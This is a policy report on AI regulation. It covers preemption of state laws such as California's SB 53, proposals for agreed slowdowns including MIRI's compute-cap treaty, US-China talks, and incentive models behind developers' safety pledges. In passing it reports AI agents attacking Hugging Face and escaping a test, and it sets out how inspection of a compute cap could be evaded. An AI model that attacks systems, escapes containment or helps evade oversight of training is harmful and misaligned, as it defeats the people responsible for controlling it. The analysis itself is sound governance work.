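In the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), President Trump argued that 50 different regulatory regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. A large company can spread its legal costs over millions of customers, but a firm with ten employees can't. State laws can also conflict. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce says that 65% of small businesses worry about rising costs from conflicting state and local AI laws.

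This argument is much stronger for laws on everyday uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, than for laws on frontier models. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts small developers from most of its duties, and a start-up that builds a scheduling app on someone else's model has none.

Supporters also say that AI is a matter of national security, which states are badly placed to judge. State officials rarely see classified intelligence. Their rules can also reach beyond their borders, because a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for each state, so a California rule can govern the model that Texans use. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter, links the growing number of state rules to a threat to national security and asks Congress to preempt some of them temporarily while lawmakers write a lasting framework.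 The security argument would be hard to answer if a state wanted to decide for itself which models were too dangerous to release, but SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents, which takes much less classified knowledge.

Trump's order also describes a race with foreign adversaries that American companies can win only if they are free of "cumbersome regulation". *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an essay on a New York state senator's page, replies that the costs are trivial for trillion-dollar companies. It adds that China regulates AI more heavily at the national level and has been catching up anyway. The argument about China depends on how many weeks a state frontier law would delay a developer, and neither side gives a figure.

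### The $600 billion estimate

In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. Cheaper government contracts would provide $39 billion and extra tax revenue $561 billion. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

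To estimate the savings on contracts, Wagener started with the roughly $126 billion that the government spent on professional services in 2024, or about $1.3 trillion over a decade. He put the productivity gain for workers who use AI at 15%, and assumed that uniform rules would increase adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% improvement, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. This calculation is correct only if "20%" means 20 percentage points. If half the workers already used AI and their number grew by a fifth, only ten more in every hundred would use it, and the saving would fall to just under $20 billion.

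The tax figure relies on a much bigger assumption, that preemption would cause all of the economic gain expected from AI. Wagener took a forecast from Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. He added up the gains over the decade and multiplied them by 17.3%, the share of GDP that the government usually collects. His table compares GDP with preemption to an official baseline that includes none of this gain, as if AI would add nothing extra if states kept their laws. If preemption caused a fifth of the gain, the extra revenue would be about $112 billion. If it caused a twentieth, the extra revenue would be $28 billion.

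Wagener calls the estimate conservative because he used the lowest of four leading forecasts of AI's economic effect. Using a low forecast guards against overstating AI's benefits, but not against overstating how much of them depends on preemption. In another version of the calculation, he estimated at most $269 billion, with higher savings on contracts and much lower tax receipts.

The estimate also leaves out any harm that state laws prevent, and it provides very little information about frontier rules. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but its data was last updated in July, before California passed SB 53.

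### The ten-year moratorium

Congress can override state laws because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. In May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee added to a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws. A coalition of civil rights and consumer groups called the ban's scope "sweeping" in the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025).

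The budget bill could pass the Senate with a simple majority, but Senate rules limit such bills to provisions that affect federal spending or revenue, and this limit shaped the ban. The House version applied directly to every state and exempted criminal laws. Senator Ted Cruz introduced a nearly identical version without that exemption, then tied it more closely to federal broadband grants after the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns (Center for American Progress, 2025). The Center thought the revised text was still a blanket ban, and that it probably put the whole $42.5 billion broadband programme at stake, not just the $500 million that the bill added.

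The ban came with no federal safety rules. Opponents complained in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* that it would replace state laws "with nothing". On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Later that year, Trump, Cruz and the Chamber of Commerce backed a new moratorium, either in the annual defence bill or by executive order, according to S&P Global (2025). Trump signed the order on 11 December.

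### What an executive order can do to state law

A president can't repeal or suspend a state law. He or she can use an executive order to direct federal officials, but those officials can act only within the powers that Congress and the Constitution give them. They can ask a court to strike down a state law, attach conditions to grants if Congress allows it, and write regulations that override state law if Congress has given their agency that power. Until one of these steps succeeds, companies have to obey the state law.

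Executive Order 14365 uses all three methods. It gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, for instance by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. It gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, including any that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The First Amendment argument could threaten SB 53, which consists largely of disclosure requirements, but a judge would have to accept it.

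Under the order, states with laws on the Commerce Secretary's list become ineligible, as far as federal law allows, for some federal broadband money that is not for building networks ("non-deployment funds"). A state can keep its AI law by giving up the money. Other agencies must consider whether to withhold discretionary grants unless a state agrees not to enforce its law. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

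Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast. He is right about the law, but a lawsuit can change a state's behaviour before any judge rules. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which Trump had criticised in the order for its ban on "algorithmic discrimination". In May 2026, with the cases undecided, Colorado replaced the act with a law based on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, though the timing doesn't prove it.

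### Utah's HB 286

The administration has also intervened over a state bill that had not become law. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican legislator who wants AI companies to publish safety protocols, proposed HB 286, the AI Transparency Act, for the 2026 session. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year.

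These large developers would have had to publish a safety plan. If a developer's chatbot had a million monthly users and minors could foreseeably use it, the developer would also have needed a child protection plan. Companies would have reported safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The letter had no legal force. The bill died in the Senate, but Keith says Fiefia withdrew it, so the senators may not have voted it down.

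The complaint about a patchwork of state laws doesn't fit Utah's HB 286 well. The bill's compute threshold, revenue threshold and 15-day deadline matched those in California's SB 53, so a company that already complied with SB 53 would have had fairly little to add apart from the child protection plan. Trump's order had also told his advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety. The administration could still object that Utah's whistleblowers would bring lawsuits, or that other states would copy the bill and amend it in different ways.

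On 23 June, Fiefia won the Republican primary for a seat in the state Senate, where his bill had died, beating the incumbent, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5%. One primary can't show how many people based their vote on AI, but opposing the White House on the issue clearly did not ruin his standing with Republican voters.

### The March framework and the FTC

Trump's order also asked his advisers for a legislative proposal, which the White House published on 20 March 2026 as a framework seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework is a recommendation to Congress and does not itself preempt state laws. Schruers welcomed its urgency, according to Broadband Breakfast, while EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

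On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that Trump's order had requested. Under the order's theory, a state that requires a model to alter truthful answers is requiring deception, so the federal ban overrides the state's law. The FTC's draft treats a law like Colorado's original act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with the federal scheme.

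EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. An agency uses a policy statement mainly to tell companies and judges how it interprets a statute, and judges can disagree. The theory also has little to do with frontier safety laws. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its safety framework, and publishing it doesn't change the model's answers.

### From a ceiling to a floor

The bills in Congress would have much more force. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft included a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the ban would have displaced a California law requiring summaries of training data and "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns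 for AI safeguards, said the draft would turn the current floor on state AI laws into a federal ceiling. Some Republicans also objected, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The sponsors narrowed the clause before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July. Section 9(b) (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports, and disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. According to Capitol Releases, the change helped win over Public Knowledge,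 a consumer group that had criticised the June draft and now backs the bill. Carson's group still objects to the clause.

The meaning of "new" could be disputed in court. If it covers only laws passed after the federal act, SB 53 would survive. But the clause also bars states from enforcing such laws, and the sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets. The sponsors probably mean "new" to cover any duty beyond the federal ones.

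Section 9 also has no expiry date, so preemption would last until Congress changed the law. Preemption under the June draft would have ended after three years. Section 9 protects anyone who builds an AI model, although the bill's duties begin at 10^26 operations. A state therefore could not require the developer of a smaller model to report on catastrophic risks, even though no federal rule would require it.

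Trahan's outline of 19 November would replace this clause with floor preemption. The federal minimum wage works similarly. States can require employers to pay more than the federal minimum, but they can't let them pay less.

### The states' objections and the industry's reply

In June, Fiefia and 202 other state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court that Congress had not meant to affect. The risk is real, because a law about how people use a chatbot can require its developer to change the model, and a company could then argue that the law regulates development.

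Fiefia also thinks states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. At a debate on 1 December, he said "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he accepted that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and wanted states to keep subjects such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. Section 9(b) divides the work in much the same way, but it would stop states from acting on catastrophic risks even if the federal rules proved too weak.

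Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. The federal law would then become the common standard in practice, and courts could settle any direct conflicts with state law as they usually do.

Schruers replied that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective", and that the industry wants a consistent approach in all 50 states. A floor doesn't guarantee consistency. If California required incident reports within 48 hours and New York required them within 24, both rules could survive, along with any differences in their definitions. Schruers also said small firms might leave states where compliance became too difficult. That argument is weak for frontier laws, for the reasons given earlier, but a large developer would still have to track every change.

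### What would be left of SB 53

The table shows what each measure would mean for SB 53. The moratorium's row describes what would have happened if Congress had passed it.

| Measure | Safety frameworks and model reports | Incident reports | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Unenforceable for ten years | Unenforceable for ten years | Probably unenforceable for ten years |
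| Executive Order 14365 | In force unless a court blocks them | In force unless a court blocks them | In force unless a court blocks it |
| March 2026 framework | In force | In force | In force |
| FTC's proposed statement | In force | In force | In force |
| June 2026 draft | Replaced by federal rules | Replaced by federal rules | Replaced by federal rules |
| FRONTIER Act, Section 9(b) | Displaced, on the sponsors' reading | Displaced, on the sponsors' reading | Probably in force |
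| Trahan's floor | In force where stricter than federal law | The 15-day deadline would give way to a federal 72 hours | In force if stricter |

Whistleblower protection probably survives Section 9(b) because it is not one of the three areas the clause covers. By the same reasoning, if Utah passed HB 286, the bill's child protection plan and whistleblowers' right to sue would survive, but its safety plan and incident reports would not.

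California would keep some influence under Section 9(b). Its Attorney General could opt in to enforcing the federal rules and could still use general consumer law against a developer that lied to its customers. But the state could no longer add duties that Congress had left out. Under Trahan's floor it presumably could, so Alder, the hypothetical company with $600 million in revenue, would still have to publish a safety framework however little it spent on AI.

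The floor would leave courts or officials to decide which of two laws is "more protective". Reporting deadlines are easy to compare, but the decision is harder when a state law covers more companies and asks less of each. Trahan has not yet published the text that would establish whether to compare whole laws or single duties. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expects Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, so for now SB 53 remains in force and the administration has to challenge state laws one at a time.

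## The case for limits agreed between companies and between countries

US state and federal laws do little to restrain a developer that trains and sells its models in China. Some people therefore want limits that apply to rival developers, and eventually rival countries, at the same time.

### Why slow down together

A developer that delays a model to fix a fault can lose customers to a less careful rival. Governments have a similar problem, because a country that holds back its own developers may only give another country the lead. If an agreement required everyone to wait, no company or country would fall behind by doing so.

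Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus among AI leaders that progress may soon have to slow, but that any lab that slows down alone would put itself at a disadvantage. Some want developers to coordinate, others want governments to create ways to slow development, and a few want a treaty that bans large training runs.

### Coordination among developers

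Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. According to Holland & Knight's legal guide for companies, *AI Pacing Agreements*, he wrote it mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors too fast for safety research to keep up, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He wanted developers to spend enough time testing and safeguarding a model before deploying it or using it to train the next one, but he did not ask them to stop development.

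Under his plan, each developer would first give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing, employee-level access to its systems. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their safety standards, and global agreements would come last, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The plan also includes strict limits on chip exports, which could give China a reason to negotiate but could also convince Beijing that the slowdown is aimed mainly at China.

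Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman promised that OpenAI would bring in outside evaluators too. An evaluator can warn that a developer is moving too fast but can't make it slow down.

Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that the three companies had been talking for weeks and were working on an industry standards body. Altman reportedly told staff that the companies would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead. The White House Accord followed later in September but set no limit on the pace of development.

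Amodei thinks a law would work better than a voluntary agreement. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes him calling regulation of all US frontier companies the "most effective method of pacing", because it would bind companies that refuse to cooperate.

### Tools for slowing down

Six weeks before Amodei's essay, employees of the leading AI companies asked Washington for a way to slow AI development. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later had more than 1,300. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

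The signatories worry about AI systems doing most of the research that produces better AI systems while companies compete hard to stay ahead. In their letter, they warn that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of the whole frontier (Fortune, 2026), and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Such tools might include a reliable measure of how much of a company's research its models are doing, or a way for one company to confirm that another has paused.

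The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which makes it easy to sign, because people who disagree about whether to slow down can still agree that it should be possible. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supports the request and reads it as preparation for later coordination. The number of signatures is good evidence that many insiders expect automated research to speed up soon, but weaker evidence that they are right.

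### A treaty with a compute cap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, wants to go much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), its governance team drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Here, "superintelligence" means AI far more capable than people, not AI in general, as Trump now uses the word.

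The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and let inspectors monitor them. The ban's threshold is a hundredth of the one in California's SB 53 and a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so nobody could lawfully train a new frontier model with today's methods.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a model that already exists. Many developers have published their models' weights, and the draft's premise is that nobody can stop people from running those models. The limit is meant to stop people from making them much more capable. The draft would also restrict research into better training algorithms, because a more efficient algorithm lets a developer build a stronger model without exceeding the cap. MIRI's team would have preferred to limit models by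 their capabilities instead of their training compute.

Inspectors could examine the training data used in monitored runs. Logging and other controls would discourage them from leaking trade secrets, classified material, or people's medical and banking records. American and Chinese companies would still have to trust inspectors not to pass their secrets to a competitor.

The draft cites precedents from nuclear arms control, including the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier proposal, drew on the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. These treaties help show that enemies can agree on limits and inspect each other. But instruments can detect the tremors and radiation of a nuclear explosion from far away, while a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre.

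### How inspectors could check a compute cap

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and how they are being used. A registry could help inspectors locate chips by recording each one when it leaves the factory and whenever someone sells, moves or scraps it. Few companies make advanced chips, so new ones would be fairly easy to record. The registry would miss smuggled chips, chips from a secret factory, and older chips whose owners never declared them. Location checks would help only with chips that inspectors already knew about.

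MIRI's draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared facility. Even with a threshold that low, someone could break the post-training limit on an undeclared cluster. Sixteen chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach the limit in about 72 days, or in six months at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

Visits to data centres would show more about how operators use their chips. Inspectors could count the chips, read the logs and repeat a small part of a training run to see whether they got the same result. This could expose a false record, but not a run at an undeclared site. An operator might also hide forbidden work between visits, unless the inspectors could account for all the chips' time.

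Power use can help to find undeclared sites. A three-month run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 32,000 H100s at 40% of full speed. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would use 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes, which an electricity company would notice. A three-month run of 10^24 FLOP, just enough to reach MIRI's cap, would need only about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt, which a factory or large office building could easily hide. Power readings also don't show whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

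Network traffic might distinguish training from ordinary use. Chips training a large model together usually exchange huge amounts of data, while a small group of chips can answer a customer without help from other chips. Inspectors could measure the traffic between groups, or limit the connections so that the groups couldn't work together. But some training methods exchange data much less often, and in reinforcement learning a model can spend most of its time producing trial answers, which looks much like ordinary use.

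All these methods work best against very large runs. A lower cap leaves a wider margin of safety, but inspectors would find it much harder to catch someone breaking it.

### Competition law

Companies that agree to slow down could break the law even if their motives are good. American antitrust law, mainly the Sherman Act, restricts agreements between competitors that leave customers with fewer or worse products. If three developers agreed to delay their next models by six months, their customers would wait longer and none would fear losing them to the other two. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, give only partial protection.

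Amodei asked the government for an antitrust exemption, a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He stressed that this was his personal opinion. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers also feared a waiver would strengthen the largest companies.

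Others think the companies don't need an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company could discuss safety with Anthropic and Google without one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes similar views from Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Stanley Woodward, its current head. Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, and offered to meet with any lab that had a concern.

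They are probably right about sharing warnings. If Anthropic learns how an agent escaped from a test, it should be able to tell OpenAI. But the 2014 statement doesn't clearly cover the agreements a slowdown would depend on, which are about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Lehane and Amodei may both be right because they are talking about different conversations.

The Justice Department can review a proposed collaboration and say whether it expects to bring a challenge. It is also reportedly considering new guidance. Such assurances would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. A law that set the pace of AI development would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

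### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other of accidents, but not to slow AI development. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover export controls on chips. Four days later, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the countries had just held their first AI dialogue.

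After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. Both governments promised another exchange, "by November 2026" in the White House text and "in November" in the Chinese one. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

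Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The leaders' meeting may count as the promised exchange, since neither side appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

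To use the incident channel, the governments also need a way to learn about incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each country would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to pass on. The United States has no federal law requiring these reports for frontier models, and California's incident reports go to a state office.

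Britain may try to bring in more countries. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, says Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants rich countries to agree on common AI standards at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Few people know what his proposed pact would contain, and he would need American and Chinese support.

### Incumbents, lost benefits and cheating

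Smaller companies fear that a slowdown would protect the leading ones. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. It says that METR gets some of its money from a charity whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

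The effect on competition would depend on the limit. Paying permanent evaluators would take a larger share of a small laboratory's budget than of Anthropic's, though a law could exempt small developers, as SB 53 largely does. A compute cap would restrict the richest developers first and give others time to catch up, but nobody could overtake them by training a bigger model. Gomez's objection is strongest when the leading companies set the terms in private.

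A slowdown would also delay any benefits of the next models. Trump has said the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology because such rules would destroy its potential. Amodei's plan would delay new models for as long as the extra safety work took. MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing models but might keep them from getting better ones for many years. Waiting that long would be reasonable if superintelligence were likely to kill everyone, but terrible if the danger were small. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, accepts such a delay and wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

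Cheating is the hardest problem for a treaty. A country that secretly kept training could gain a decisive lead over one that had stopped. Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. Supporters of a cap can answer that a run small enough to hide would probably be too small to produce superintelligence. This is a good answer with today's algorithms, but it weakens each time someone finds a more efficient way to train. The treaty would therefore have to restrict research as well as chips, and a few researchers with a new idea would be much harder to detect than a data centre.

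## Do commercial incentives keep developers to their own rules?

Supporters of self-regulation expect customers, courts and investors to punish a careless developer, while supporters of agreed limits expect competition to outweigh all three. Researchers have modelled this conflict for more than a decade, and the events of 2026 provide some evidence about which pressure is stronger.

### A race with one winner

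Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team whose capability minus safety level is highest wins the race. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e, or "enmity", is how much the team minds losing to a rival.

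Suppose none of n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, in which case lowering safety only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The team stops lowering its safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, which gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

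With two teams and both µ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the risk rises to 80%. If the two teams minded losing only half as much, they would take full precautions and the risk would disappear. If both teams know how capable the other is, the risk rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This is a reason to be cautious about publishing capabilities, but not safeguards.

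The model assumes a single prize, but AI companies sell competing systems side by side for years. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) allows for a race that never ends, and accepts that being first may bring no advantage if followers can learn from the leader. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI at the time. They argue that markets, liability law and regulation push AI companies towards safety, but more weakly than they push companies in other industries. Buyers can't easily judge an AI system's safety, and much of the harm would fall on other people. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but courts and regulators make it expensive for them to sell a dangerous drug.

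Askell and colleagues think rivals can still cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. Cooperation is more likely if companies trust each other, gain a lot when everyone is careful, and lose a lot when everyone is careless. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful alone and gains little by cheating.

### A worked example

Suppose two developers can each test a new model fully or skip most of the testing. If they make the same choice, each earns 50. If only one skips, it launches first and earns 80, while its rival earns 20. Each developer that skips adds a 20% chance of an accident that does 200 worth of harm, so each adds an expected harm of 40.

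| Choice | First developer earns | Second developer earns | Expected harm | Total after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Only the second skips | 20 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Both skip | 50 | 50 | 80 | 20 |

Skipping testing earns a developer 30 more, whatever its rival does, but causes 40 in harm. A developer that bears none of that harm will therefore skip testing. It will test only if it bears more than three quarters of the harm, because its share then exceeds the 30 it would gain by skipping.

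If each developer bears half the harm it causes, both still skip testing, and each ends up with 30 after paying its share. Each would have had 50 if both had tested. Neither gains by testing alone, because a developer that tests while its rival skips earns only 20. An enforceable agreement to test would make both developers richer and everyone else safer.

Liability makes a developer pay after an accident. If victims could always prove their case and collect, the developer would expect to pay 40 and would test. If they succeeded only half the time, it would expect to pay 20 and would skip testing. Bankruptcy weakens liability further, because a company worth 120 can't pay more than that however bad the accident is, so its expected cost is at most 24. Fines also have to be large to deter skipping. If each unit in the example were $10 million, skipping would earn $300 million, and California's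 maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be little deterrent.

Insurance can strengthen or weaken a developer's incentive to test. If an insurer charges every developer the same premium, a careless one pays nothing extra and no longer fears a lawsuit. If the insurer checks for testing and charges a developer that skips it 40, the amount the insurer expects to pay out, the developer will test. Compulsory insurance would also reduce the problem of developers going bankrupt before they pay full damages, although Askell and colleagues warn that some AI disasters could be too large for any insurer to cover.

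Customers can make testing more profitable than skipping it. Suppose buyers can see which developer skipped testing and move 35 worth of business to its careful rival. A developer that skips alone then earns 45 and its rival 55, so testing is more profitable whatever the other company does. But this works only if buyers can tell who tested, and if both developers skip, buyers have no safer company to turn to.

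Reputation usually suffers only after an accident. If an accident cost a developer 100 in later sales, the expected loss would be 20, which is too little to make it test. Adding lawsuits that recover half the harm would raise the expected loss to 40, which is enough. Several weak incentives can therefore work together. The numbers are invented, so the three-quarters figure doesn't apply to any real company, but real developers face the same kinds of gains and losses.

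### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework used to include a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The company dropped this commitment when it rewrote the framework in February 2026.

Anthropic explained that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. The company also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards on its own. It cited a RAND report that found protecting a model's weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible".

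Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation to explain the rewrite. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, though it says this had not yet happened. The rewrite is therefore direct evidence that a developer loosened a rule because of pressure it expected. But a company would probably rather blame its rivals than admit to wanting the revenue, so Anthropic's explanation may be incomplete.

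In Version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic still promises delays in two situations, but only for "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will delay such a model if it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay if all its competitors with models at that level can make such a case and it can't match them. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but doesn't promise to.

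This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest. In the worked example, Anthropic would promise to test if it had no rival or if its rival tested, but not if its rival skipped testing. Yet even if only Anthropic tested, the expected harm would fall from 80 to 40. To justify going ahead without testing, Anthropic needs its further claim that a careful company that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research or influence the industry. That may be true, but any developer could say the same about itself.

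The rewrite also added some checks. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks from other companies' models, its board and the trust that helps choose its directors must both approve. The company must also publish its comparison with competitors. Anthropic gave up a promise about future models, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

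People disagree about how firm the promise was. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new, more flexible approach with tying the company "to the mast". In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy did tie the company to the mast. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says many close observers think the company broke its commitments. Even if the wording allowed the change, competitors have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can withdraw before it becomes a burden.

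### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

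These conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of a careless rival's, but its safeguards could still fall a long way if the rival had almost none. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other developers' models already pose when it makes ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not apply the clause's conditions to these decisions, so competition could influence a release without any announcement.

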